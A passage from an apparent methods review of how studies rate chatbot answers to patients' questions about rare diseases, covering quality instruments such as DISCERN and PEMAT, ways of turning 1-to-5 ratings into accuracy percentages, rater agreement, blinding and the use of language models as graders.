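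Charnock states that DISCERN "cannot be used to assess the scientific quality or accuracy" of the evidence behind a text, because that would require checking other sources. Since DISCERN doesn't require this checking, patients can use it without specialist knowledge. A leaflet that clearly describes a benefit the drug doesn't have can still score well on the item about benefits.

Some researchers use DISCERN as a measure of accuracy anyway. *Evaluation of large language model-generated medical information on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025) describes it as a way to evaluate "accuracy and comprehensiveness", and *Large language models and child mortality* (2026) presents its DISCERN scores under the heading "Reliability and accuracy". The child mortality paper also interprets a median of 34 as generally high reliability, but Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Readability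 of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, use categories in which 34 is poor. *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* (2026) uses a five-item version of DISCERN with a maximum of 5 points, so a DISCERN score is hard to interpret without knowing its scale.

PEMAT-P, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), has 17 items on whether readers can understand a text and 7 on whether they can tell what to do next. AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* warns that a text can be very understandable and still contain inaccurate information. It also recommends a separate readability test, because PEMAT does not include one. Readability formulas measure the length of words and sentences, so nonsense written in short words and sentences gets a good score.

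Dobbins, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A Tool That Assesses the Evidence, Transparency, and Usability*, developed the Web Resource Rating for a website about healthy aging. They considered including an accuracy check but left it out because it would have required subject experts. Of the 13 items, six concern the research behind a page (such as whether it draws on clinical trials or guidelines), five concern transparency, and two concern usability. Several items suit a web page much better than a chatbot's answer, including whether advertising is labelled, whether readers can send feedback and whether the text can be resized.

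### Ten chatbots and one question about MOGAD

In *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query* (2026), Sönmez, Yetkin and colleagues used several of these scales to rate the same chatbot answers about MOGAD. In this rare disease, the immune system attacks a protein in the insulation around nerve fibers, causing inflammation of the optic nerves, spinal cord or brain. On 24 May 2025, the researchers asked ten chatbots, "What is MOGAD, and how is MOGAD treated?" They based the wording on common Google searches, turned off web search, and asked each chatbot once.

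Seven neurologists then scored the ten answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The paper inconsistently describes one of the seven, who helped design the study, as both blinded and not blinded. The table gives the median scores, along with each answer's length and Flesch-Kincaid reading grade level.

| Chatbot | DISCERN (16–80) | PEMAT-P, understandability (%) | WRR (%) | School grade | Words |
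|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 50 | 46.0 | 32.1 | 16.5 | 369 |
| DeepSeek | 48 | 52.6 | 19.6 | 17.6 | 295 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 54.0 | 23.2 | 18.2 | 369 |
| Gemini Advanced | 44 | 63.0 | 23.2 | 18.5 | 419 |
| Perplexity Pro | 40 | 52.6 | 26.8 | 16.6 | 303 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 38 | 47.3 | 23.2 | 17.6 | 293 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 36 | 46.0 | 23.2 | 16.9 | 260 |
| Claude 3.7 | 36 | 46.0 | 26.8 | 18.6 | 210 |
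| Claude 3.5 | 24 | 33.0 | 10.7 | 17.5 | 110 |
| Copilot | 23 | 17.0 | 3.6 | 13.5 | 118 |

(The paper's own table gives Copilot's WRR score as 2.6, but its text gives 3.6, which is the only value that fits the reported spread.)

The best chatbot differed by measure. Grok 3 had the highest scores for treatment information and citations but tied for sixth on understandability, where Gemini Advanced came first. Copilot's answer was the easiest to read by the readability formula, but the neurologists rated it the hardest to understand. Both can be true because short sentences improve the formula's score even if the text is badly organized or explains too little. All the answers were well above the eighth-grade reading level, the maximum recommended for public health information.

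Length probably explains part of the DISCERN ranking. The five highest-scoring answers were also the five longest, and the two lowest-scoring were the only ones under 200 words. DISCERN awards points for each topic covered, so a chatbot that writes 110 words by default will miss many of those topics. A patient who asked it for more detail might get a much better answer, but the study included no follow-up questions.

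Perplexity's answer tied for the second-highest score on the Web Resource Rating, even though Perplexity had confused "MOGAD" with unrelated terms such as "Monad" and cited sources about irrelevant drugs and conditions. Sönmez and colleagues point out that the instrument measures whether citations are visible and how many there are, but not whether they are appropriate. None of the instruments in the study measured whether the statements about MOGAD were true, so the study can't show which chatbot was most accurate.

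Sönmez and colleagues also report that paid chatbots scored higher than free ones, with a median DISCERN score of 42 against 33 (p < 0.001). This comparison is weaker than it looks. With six paid chatbots and four free ones, the statistical test they used cannot give a p-value below about 0.01, however large the difference. They must have counted the seven neurologists' scores for each answer as separate observations, treating ten answers as seventy. There were also clear exceptions. DeepSeek, which was free, came second on DISCERN, and the free ChatGPT-4 scored slightly higher than the paid ChatGPT-4.5.

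### Three accuracies from the same ratings

Jeon and colleagues published enough detail about their 1-to-5 ratings to compare three ways of turning them into a percentage. The first counts only scores of 4 and 5 as accurate. The second subtracts 1 from the mean score and divides by 4, so that 1 becomes 0% and 5 becomes 100%. The third counts every score above 2 as accurate.

| Rule | ChatGPT o1-preview | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Perplexity Sonar Huge |
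|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 4 and 5 count | 85.5% | 82.8% | 78.2% | 36.0% |
| Mean, rescaled to 0–100 | 81% | 79% | 78% | 59% |
| Everything above 2 counts | 98.5% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 92.4% |

Perplexity's accuracy is 36%, 59% or 92%, depending on which scores count as accurate, although the answers and ratings are the same. ChatGPT's varies much less, from 81% to 98.5%, because most of its scores were 4s and 5s, which count under every rule. The gap between the two chatbots therefore shrinks from almost 50 percentage points to 6. Gemini is ahead of Claude if only 4s and 5s count, but very slightly behind if 3s count too.

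Perplexity's result depends heavily on whether a 3 counts as accurate, because more than half of its scores were 3s. Jeon and colleagues treated a 3 as satisfactory, a 2 as a sign of inaccurate information and a 1 as a sign of serious factual errors. By those definitions, 92% is roughly the share of ratings in which the rater found no inaccuracy worth marking down, and 36% is the share in which the rater judged the answer good. Both figures are useful, but calling either one simply "accuracy" would be misleading.

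The rescaled mean is harder to interpret because it treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The first step probably matters more to a patient, since it is the difference between an inaccurate answer and a satisfactory one. Some researchers divide the mean by 5 instead, which would give Perplexity 67%. That method has the same problem and also gives 20% to an answer with the lowest possible score.

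### Visible sources and Perplexity's rank

Perplexity came last in the Korean study, where the raters' score took accuracy into account. It usually does much better in studies that use DISCERN or the JAMA benchmarks, partly because it shows its sources.

The study by Chen and colleagues is a good illustration, although it covers primary aldosteronism, which is too common to be a rare disease. In this condition, the adrenal glands make too much of the hormone aldosterone, which raises blood pressure. On 27 July 2026, the team asked ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity 17 questions based on Google searches. Two raters with medical backgrounds scored the answers.

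| Median score | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA benchmarks (0–4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EQIP (0–100) | 60 | 55 | 75 | 70 |
| GQS (1–5) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| DISCERN, all 17 questions | 33 | 36 | 43 | 42 |
| DISCERN, 2 treatment questions | 49 | 51 | 48.5 | 53 |

The chatbots differed most consistently on the JAMA benchmarks, which concern only the origin and date of information. They differed least on the Global Quality Score, where no two chatbots differed significantly after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. Chen and colleagues attribute Copilot and Perplexity's advantage to traceability and warn readers not to take it as evidence of greater factual accuracy, which they did not measure.

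Another problem with the DISCERN scores is that only two of the 17 questions were about treatment. Raters gave an answer a 1 for each treatment item it didn't address, so a perfect answer to "What is secondary hyperaldosteronism?" that never mentioned treatment would get 7 points for items 9 to 15 and could score at most 52 out of 80. The differences between such answers come mainly from the reliability items, three of which concern sources, dates and further support. On the two treatment questions, ChatGPT's median rose from 33 to 49, while Copilot's rose only from 43 to 48.5 and went from highest to lowest. Two questions are too few to establish a new ranking, but the change shows that the original ranking depended heavily on which questions were counted.

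Chen and colleagues scored irrelevant items as 1 because DISCERN has no "not applicable" option, but the University of Oxford's *Instructions* tell raters to use their judgement and exclude a question that isn't relevant. Excluding seven of the 16 items, though, would go well beyond the occasional exception the instructions allow for. It would be better not to use DISCERN for questions that aren't about treatment.

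*Quality, transparency, and readability of artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for fibrous dysplasia, a rare disease in which abnormal fibrous tissue replaces parts of the bone. The researchers entered ten Google search phrases into the same four products on 11 August 2026. Perplexity had the highest median DISCERN score, 43, against 36.5 for Copilot, 32.5 for ChatGPT 5.5 and 30.5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It also led on EQIP and the JAMA benchmarks, but tied with ChatGPT on the Global Quality Score. Only one of the ten phrases explicitly asked about treatment. Ying and colleagues suggest that visible sources may explain Perplexity's lead. They did not assess factual accuracy either.

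A study of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a rare and usually fatal scarring of the lungs, allows a more direct comparison because it includes a separate score for correctness. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots and idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Yumrukuz Şenel, Ayan and colleagues (2026) put six questions to four chatbots in September 2025, and five lung specialists rated all the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and agreement with guidelines. They applied DISCERN only to the answers about available treatments, as its designers intended.

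| Median score | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | 40 | 46 | 51 | 55 |
| Accuracy and agreement with guidelines (1–5) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| PEMAT-P, understandability (%) | 75.0 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 66.7 |

ChatGPT tied for first on accuracy but came last on DISCERN, where Copilot, rated the least accurate, came second. Perplexity led on DISCERN, but its answers were the hardest to understand and, by a readability formula, the hardest to read.

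Perplexity scored 15 points higher than ChatGPT on DISCERN, and about 8 of those points came from two items, stating sources and pointing to further support. Perplexity had a median of 5 on each, while ChatGPT had a median of 1. Much of the rest of the gap came from content that patients would want, because Perplexity also explained better how the treatments work and what their risks are.

In the child mortality study, almost all of the advantage of Microsoft's Bing AI, the search-based chatbot, came from the reliability items. Its median total was 42, against 32 for ChatGPT and 29 for Claude. On the reliability items it scored 28, against 17 and 15. The three scored nearly the same on the treatment items, at 11, 11.5 and 10.

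These results show how a chatbot could come last for correctness and first on DISCERN. In the Korean study, all four raters gave Perplexity's answers about inheriting ROHHAD the lowest possible score. A rater using DISCERN would have given those answers some credit for citing blogs, because the citations let a reader see where the claims came from. No study has yet found the same set of Perplexity's answers to be last for correctness and first on DISCERN. Its last place was for a 2024 version answering in Korean, and its first places were for later versions answering different questions in English.

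One way to remove the advantage is to drop the items about sources. *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity* (2025) excluded items 4, 5 and 7, on the grounds that chatbots do not routinely provide references. But a link to a good source lets patients check the answer or show the source to their doctor. Scoring the quality of sources separately keeps that information without treating it as a measure of correctness. Raters would have to open the links, because a citation helps only if the page is trustworthy and supports the claim.

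### Overall scores and dangerous answers

With so many instruments, there is a reasonable case for a single overall score. Patients have to choose one chatbot, and few could weigh six scores against each other. A single score chosen in advance also prevents researchers and companies from picking whichever measure suits them. In the MOGAD study, for example, the makers of Grok, Gemini and Copilot could each advertise that their chatbot came first on at least one measure.

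*Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (2026) uses QAMAI, an instrument designed for this purpose. It adds up scores for accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness, source quality and usefulness, for a total between 6 and 30. The weakness of such a total is that high scores in some areas make up for low scores in others. An answer with the lowest score for accuracy and full marks for everything else would get 26 out of 30. It would be among the most dangerous answers, because false information is easy to believe when it is clear, relevant and well presented.

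Averaging over many questions also hides dangerous answers, even if raters score only accuracy. Claude's mean in the Korean study was 4.13, including an answer that put a parent's chance of having another child with Down syndrome at 1%. All four raters scored that answer 1. If they had scored it 5, Claude's mean would have been 4.17. The most serious error in the study lowered Claude's mean by 0.04 points, as much as if clumsy wording had reduced sixteen ratings from 5 to 4. A median would probably not have changed.

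*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026) gives harmful answers a negative score, which makes each one lower the average more but still lets good answers cancel it out. A better solution is to report the rate of severe errors alongside the average, which measures typical quality. In the Korean study, answers with a mean score below 2 reasonably approximate severe errors. Perplexity gave three such answers out of 102, Claude gave one, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. Claude and Gemini had almost the same overall mean, so the count adds information that the mean doesn't capture.

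A separate rate for unsafe answers also depends on judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as severe. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (2026) reports that 28 of 300 answers about nerve pain in diabetes were unsafe or potentially unsafe. Of these, 10 were minor, 12 moderate and 6 major, so the rate is 9.3% if all of them count and 2% if only the major ones do. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), a study of mouth ulcers, leaving out five minor cases reduced the number of unsafe answers from 16 to 11 out of 150 and brought the difference between the chatbots closer to statistical significance (from p = 0.565 to p = 0.078).

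Researchers can limit this problem by fixing the definition before they see the results. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* (2026) provides a usable definition, under which an answer was unsafe if any statement in it could plausibly contribute to harm, such as delayed care, misuse of medication or a missed warning sign. An omission did not automatically count if it was unlikely to change what a patient does. The researchers also decided in advance how to separate minor, moderate and major concerns. For rare diseases, raters would need to judge harm in light of the particular disease, as the dehydration advice in the kidney study shows.

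Severe errors are also so rare that estimates of their rates are imprecise. In the diabetes study, unsafe answers ranged from 3 of 60 (5%) for ChatGPT to 9 of 60 (15%) for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, and the overall comparison between chatbots was not significant. Finding no severe errors in 102 answers, as with ChatGPT and Gemini in Korean, is still compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. The rate is therefore more useful as a warning than for ranking chatbots. It is most useful when researchers also publish the questions and the errors, as Jeon and colleagues did for the worst ones. A parent planning another pregnancy can then see that the risk to a future child should be checked with a genetic counselor.

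## How far raters agree, and grading by another model

A specialist's score is useful for comparing chatbots only if other specialists would give a similar one. Researchers usually check this by measuring how closely the raters in their own study agree. Measured agreement ranges from almost none to nearly perfect. How carefully the raters worked explains only part of that range, because the standard measure also depends on how much the answers differ in quality.

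### The intraclass correlation

The standard measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from the raters, who differ in strictness and in how heavily they weigh a given error. In terms of variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance from raters)

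An ICC of 1 means that all raters gave each answer the same score. With an ICC near 0, the scores are almost useless for telling which answers are better. The two main studies below used a version that measures agreement on the scores themselves, so a rater who always scores one point lower than the others reduces the ICC, even if all the raters rank the answers in the same order. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses* (2026), a study of dental questions, gives the full formula for this version.

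Researchers can report the ICC for one rater or for the mean of the whole panel. The panel's mean is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging k raters divides the rater variance by k, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula, where r is the ICC for one rater:

ICC for the mean of k raters = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026), for example, the ICC for accuracy was 0.250 for one rater and 0.500 for the mean of three, as the formula predicts. A reader who compares one study's panel figure with another's single-rater figure will therefore see a difference that may not exist. However, averaging the raters' scores won't remove an error they all share, such as an outdated fact they all learned.

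### Five rheumatologists and three lymphatic specialists

Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, asked German patient organisations for the 20 most important questions about each of four diseases: lupus, Sjögren disease, systemic sclerosis and inflammatory muscle disease. Between 20 August and 7 October 2025, they put these 80 questions in German to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Google Search, using Google's AI-written summary as its answer. Five rheumatologists scored the answers from 1 (excellent) to 5 (inadequate) without knowing which system had produced them. They also ranked the four answers to each question from best to worst.

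The rheumatologists agreed poorly, with an ICC of 0.109 for one rater and 0.379 for the mean of five. The second figure is consistent with the first (5 × 0.109 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.109) = 0.38). At that level of agreement, the mean rating of about 33 rheumatologists would be needed to reach an ICC of 0.80. Patients, who rated empathy, clarity and trustworthiness in groups of five, also agreed poorly, with single-rater ICCs between 0.068 and 0.204.

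Three specialists scored answers about complex lymphatic anomalies for Zhao and colleagues, with an ICC of 0.852. That figure is for a single rater, so it should be compared with 0.109, not 0.379. The formula gives an ICC of about 0.95 for the mean of the three specialists' scores.

Several differences between the studies could have contributed to this gap. Zhao and colleagues gave their raters a definition of accuracy, which covered misinformation, current standards of care and supporting evidence. The three raters all help lead centers for the same small group of diseases and probably share many views. Kremer and colleagues gave their rheumatologists no training, and published one ICC for them without specifying whether it refers to correctness, empathy, comprehensibility or the rankings. The answers being rated were also very different.

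### Why good answers can lower agreement

Suppose raters' scores typically differ from an answer's true quality by 0.6 points, a rater variance of 0.36. The same raters score two sets of answers, one that mixes excellent and terrible answers and one in which nearly all the answers are good.

| | Mixed answers | Uniformly good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between answers | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| Variance from raters | 0.36 | 0.36 |
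| ICC for one rater | 1.44 ÷ 1.80 = 0.80 | 0.04 ÷ 0.40 = 0.10 |
| ICC for the mean of five | 0.95 | 0.36 |

The raters are equally careful in both cases, but the ICC drops from 0.80 to 0.10 because the answers differ much less from one another.

The two studies resemble these two cases. In the lymphatic study, the models' means ran from 2.64 to 4.77, and each small model's answers also varied widely. In the rheumatology study, mean correctness for every combination of system and disease fell between 1.23 and 1.98, at the good end of the scale.

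A rough calculation suggests that similar answers probably explain much of the rheumatologists' low agreement, and noisier rating some of the rest. The spread of scores in the lymphatic study implies a rater variance of about 0.26, or errors of about half a point. If the rheumatologists were equally consistent, their ICC of 0.109 would mean that the true quality of the answers varied by only about 0.18 points. The published mean correctness scores vary slightly more than that, even before counting differences between individual questions, so the rheumatologists' ratings were probably noisier.

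Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the same effect in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Ten physicians marked short answers as correct or incorrect, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of their ratings for a very small model, Gemma 3 4B, and 82.9% for its larger relative, Gemma 3 27B. But kappa was lower for the small model (0.618 against 0.656). Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so two physicians who marked nearly every answer as incorrect would often have agreed by chance.

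A high ICC can therefore give false confidence, because adding a few weak models to a study raises the ICC without making the raters any better at separating the strong ones. GPT-4's 25 answers in the lymphatic study all scored close to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If Zhao and colleagues had tested only GPT-4, or GPT-4 against equally good models, the same three specialists might have agreed no better than the rheumatologists.

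A low ICC for single answers also doesn't rule out a consistent overall preference, because random disagreements largely cancel out over hundreds of rankings. The rheumatologists ranked Gemini first in 63% of their rankings and last in only 6%, and patients ranked it first in 59%. Google Search came last in 57% of the physicians' rankings, partly because the researchers counted it as last on the eight questions it didn't answer. These rankings reflect overall impression. Kremer and colleagues found significant differences between the systems in empathy, comprehensibility and overall impression, but reported none in correctness, so Gemini's lead is not evidence that it was more accurate.

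### Training raters

Raters who have never discussed the scale may use it differently, which is the reason to train them. One may give a 3 to any answer with an omission, while another gives it only for factual errors. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), three surgeons scored ten practice answers together and discussed their differences before rating answers about mouth cancer. Their ICC in a later round of scoring was 0.965.

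The training's contribution is hard to judge because no untrained group rated the same answers. Clear categories may achieve much of the same result. The ten physicians in the study by Philipp and colleagues reached a mean kappa of 0.612 without discussion or practice. They had written guidelines, a reference answer for every question and only two verdicts to choose from, plus the option to abstain. But even detailed criteria leave room for disagreement. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark in which raters check answers against lists of specific criteria, two physicians agreed on only 75.6% of the 911 items they both rated (kappa 0.512).

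Training can also make raters agree on a mistake. If the person leading the session is wrong about a treatment, the others may adopt the error, and the ICC will rise. Definitions and practice are still useful for rare diseases, since a general specialist may know little about a given disease. The practice answers should come from outside the test set so that the raters' scores for the test answers stay independent.

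### Hiding which chatbot wrote the answer

Raters who know that an answer came from a chatbot they like, or from a chatbot at all, may score it differently. Blinding raters by removing the chatbot's name is often not enough to prevent this, because chatbots' answers differ in length, layout, tone and use of citations, and an experienced user may recognize them. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared ChatGPT's advice on medication with physicians' advice, and all three evaluators could reliably tell which answers came from ChatGPT.

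Vollmer and colleagues tested whether more thorough editing would solve the problem. They compared models answering from memory with the same models given passages from a clinical guideline, and used a program to remove all citations and mentions of sources from the answers. Raters then guessed whether each answer had used the guideline, and were right 98.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suspect that guideline-based answers are recognizable because they are more complete and better supported. If so, editing could not disguise them without making them worse.

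This failure shows a limit of the ICC, which can rise when raters share a bias. The surgeons agreed almost perfectly in the same round in which they could tell the two kinds of answer apart, so all three may have scored guideline-based answers higher because they expected them to be better. One guideline-based chatbot's average also rose from 3.80 to 4.78 when the panel scored it again without its citations, a larger change than most of the differences between leading chatbots reported in earlier sections.

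Software can recognize a chatbot's style too. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that identified which of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) wrote a text with 97.1% accuracy, when guessing would give 20%. ChatGPT tended to explain at length, while Claude was more concise. The chatbots' styles therefore differ detectably, though these results don't show that a busy physician could tell them apart.

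*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that blinding may not matter much. Five physicians gave AI answers to difficult clinical questions a median satisfaction score of 4.0 both when they knew the source and when they didn't (p = 0.90). This is weak evidence about accuracy ratings, because the physicians scored satisfaction. The two stages also used different questions, and the physicians ran their own searches in one stage but received prepared answers in the other. Either difference could have offset an effect of blinding.

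Researchers can strengthen blinding by editing all the answers into a similar style. For *AI in the Hot Seat* (2026), a cardiologist edited answers from seven models to match the style of five physicians' answers without changing the clinical content. The researchers told the 30 evaluators that they were comparing twelve trainee doctors and never mentioned AI. However, evaluators then no longer score what a patient would see, since layout, disclaimers and links are part of a chatbot's answer, and an editor may accidentally remove something useful. This is acceptable when raters are judging whether statements are correct, but they need the original format to judge clarity or trustworthiness. In either case, researchers can easily check whether the blinding worked by asking raters afterwards to guess the source, as Vollmer and colleagues did.

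### Revising scores after discussion

The raters in the Korean genetic counseling study revised many of their scores after discussion. Such revision is most justified for rare diseases, since often only one member of a panel has treated the condition and can recognize a subtle error.

When raters discuss their disagreements, a senior or confident rater may talk colleagues out of correct scores. Discussion also raises agreement whether or not it improves the scores, so an ICC calculated afterward is a poor measure of how reliable the original ratings were. If researchers settle every disagreement and publish only the final score, as in one of the studies of retinitis pigmentosa, readers can't check how closely the raters agreed at first.

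Philipp and colleagues kept their raters' judgements independent. Two physicians scored most of the answers separately, and when an answer had no majority verdict, another physician rated it without discussion. This settled 2,537 of the 2,770 unresolved answers. About 2% of all answers still had no majority verdict, and the researchers excluded them from the accuracy figures. However, a vote can't correct an error that only one rater has noticed. The most informative approach is to publish the independent scores and their ICC, then have the raters discuss their scores and publish the revised ones with the reasons for each change.

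### Grading with a language model

Specialists' time is the main obstacle to larger studies. An automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers, takes seconds. Zhao and colleagues tested six graders on rare disease questions. GPT-4 took 1.7 seconds and cost less than one US cent per answer.

The graders scored the 150 answers written by the six small models. With a reference answer, a grader received the question, a good answer and the answer to be scored. Without one, it had to rely on its own knowledge of the disease. The researchers also tried four older metrics that compare the words or meaning of an answer with those of the reference. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the mean of the three physicians' scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores put the answers in the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

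| Method | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.758 | 0.690 |
| GPT-4o | 0.727 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 0.596 | 0.409 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.552 | 0.388 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.506 | 0.183 |
| BERTScore (similar meaning) | 0.406 | – |
| BLEU (shared phrases) | 0.361 | – |
| ROUGE-L (shared word sequences) | 0.325 | – |
| METEOR (matching words) | 0.240 | – |

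(The paper's text gives lower figures without a reference for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 0.661 and 0.662.)

Similarity metrics grade answers poorly because a false sentence can look almost identical to a true one, and a correct answer may share few phrases with the reference. For example, "This disease is inherited" and "This disease is not inherited" differ by one word. METEOR scored DeepSeek-R1-8B above Mistral-7B, although the physicians had rated Mistral's answers much higher.

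Most graders did better with a reference, and DeepSeek-R1-14B gained the most. This makes sense for rare diseases, since a small model may lack the information to identify an error but can still detect that two texts disagree. Even GPT-4 fell short of an additional specialist. Given an ICC of 0.852, a fourth physician's scores should correlate with the mean of the other three at roughly 0.9.

GPT-4's correlation with the physicians dropped to 0.508 when the researchers divided the scores into low (1 to 3) and high (4 or 5). Most of this drop comes from reducing a five-point scale to two categories, which discards information. For two normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.76 falls to about 0.55 if each is split at the middle. The lower figure still matters to anyone who wants to use a grader to decide which answers are good enough to show patients.

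The graders were better at ranking whole models. GPT-4o, given the reference answers, put the six models in the same order as the physicians, and GPT-4 reversed only one pair. But the graders didn't score on the same scale as the physicians. Gemma3-27B, for example, gave five of the six models means between 3.76 and 4.00, while the physicians' means for the same models ranged from 2.93 to 3.53. An automated score of 4 in one study therefore can't be compared with a specialist's 4 in another.

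Zhao and colleagues also looked for several common problems:

- **Instructions.** They tried four prompts, from a bare request for a score to a full definition with a scoring guide. The correlations for GPT-4 and GPT-4o stayed between 0.699 and 0.761 with a reference. The open models were more sensitive to the wording.
- **Length.** The graders' scores barely depended on how long an answer was, with correlations from 0.025 to 0.162. The corresponding figure for the physicians was 0.167. The researchers did not lengthen answers artificially to see whether scores would rise, which would be a stronger test.
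- **Consistency.** Over 50 repetitions, GPT-4's scores hardly varied. GPT-4o was also stable overall, with one striking exception, an answer about whether a rare lymphatic disease can be inherited. The physicians had given it a 5, but GPT-4o gave it a 5 in 52% of runs, a 3 in 14% and a 1 in 34%. GPT-4 had written that answer, and its answers also served as the references, so GPT-4o may have been comparing a text with itself.
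- **Favoritism.** Gemma3 scored its older relative Gemma2 0.85 points above the physicians' mean. It was almost as generous to LLaMA3.2, at 0.83 points, so general leniency is a better explanation than favoritism.

The favoritism test left out the most important case, whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the two best graders, favor models from their own family. The researchers used GPT-4's answers as references and removed them from the comparison, so neither grader scored a model from its own family against competing models.

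Using GPT-4's answers as references is the main weakness of the study. Physicians had rated them highly, but one wrong detail in a reference can lead a grader to mark down every answer that gets that detail right. A newer chatbot could lose points for mentioning a drug approved after GPT-4's training. GPT graders may also give higher scores to answers worded like GPT-4's. Zhao and colleagues reply that their best graders still agreed fairly well with physicians when given no references. Similarity to GPT-4 therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, but the references may still have skewed some grades.

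The errors in individual cases are more worrying than the averages. GPT-4 sometimes gave high scores to well-organized answers that misstated how a disease develops or is inherited, and low scores to cautious answers that the physicians considered acceptable. Mistakes about inheritance are among the most harmful errors in chatbots' answers to families, as the Down syndrome question in the Korean study showed.

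### Graders in 2026 studies

Newer models can still have these problems. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with physicians as graders on five tasks involving diagnosis and treatment decisions. On three tasks, the best of the three models agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with each other, but no model did so on all five. The models also differed greatly in strictness, as their mean scores on two of the tasks show.

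| Mean score given, % of maximum | Physicians | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 88 | 80 | 71 | 77 |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 74 | 59 | 57 | 74 |

Claude was the harshest grader of the case conferences but scored a set of emergency cases more generously than physicians did (82% against 78%), so adding a fixed number of points to a strict grader's scores would not correct for the differences between graders. A model's reported accuracy could change by up to 17 percentage points depending on which company's model graded it.

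Buckley and colleagues got better results by training a smaller open model on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians on the case conferences rose from 82% to 92%, higher than any of the three larger models. Adding five scored examples to the smaller model's prompt instead had inconsistent effects and reduced agreement on one task. This suggests that a few dozen carefully scored answers might be more useful for building a grader than access to the newest model, although nobody seems to have tested this on patients' questions about rare diseases.

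Evidence is mixed on whether models favor their own answers when grading. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference for a grader's own answers on the four tasks they checked. Philipp and colleagues, who tested nine smaller or cheaper models, report that four of five rated their own answers more favorably than graders from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Their measure doesn't separate favoritism from leniency, since a grader that rates all answers leniently will also rate its own leniently. A more convincing test would compare how leniently each grader rates its own answers with how leniently it rates other models' answers.

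Hiding which model wrote an answer is unlikely to prevent a grading model from favoring models from its own developer. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was given stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it named the right company for 98% of them. Medical answers may have a less distinctive style, and a grader that recognizes a model from its own developer does not necessarily favor it. A simple precaution is to report results from a second grader whenever the main one comes from the same developer as a tested model, as *JHealthBench-L* does.

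Agreement is highest when the task is narrow, as in two studies that gave the grader clearly defined categories. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026), the grader sorted a chatbot's answers to real patients' questions about surgery into four categories and matched the physicians' verdicts 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). In the study by Philipp and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus nearly as well as an individual physician did (kappa 0.694 versus 0.709).

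Model graders agree less with physicians when the criterion is vaguer. The grader in the rheumatology chatbot study agreed well with physicians on safety and correctness but only moderately on whether an answer was ready to give to patients. Both rheumatologists gave the top rating for readiness far more often than the grader did, so the grader's figure of 21.9% probably understates how many answers were ready. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes similar differences between criteria in other research and recommends checking a grader against physicians on each criterion separately.

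Agreement rates also depend on how agreement is defined. Vollmer and colleagues report that their grader came within one point of the experts 95.7% of the time. On a five-point scale where most answers deserve a 4 or 5, a grader could do nearly as well by giving every answer a 4, so their correlation of 0.81 is more informative. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a paper on software that writes rare disease case reports, counts scores up to two points apart as agreement.

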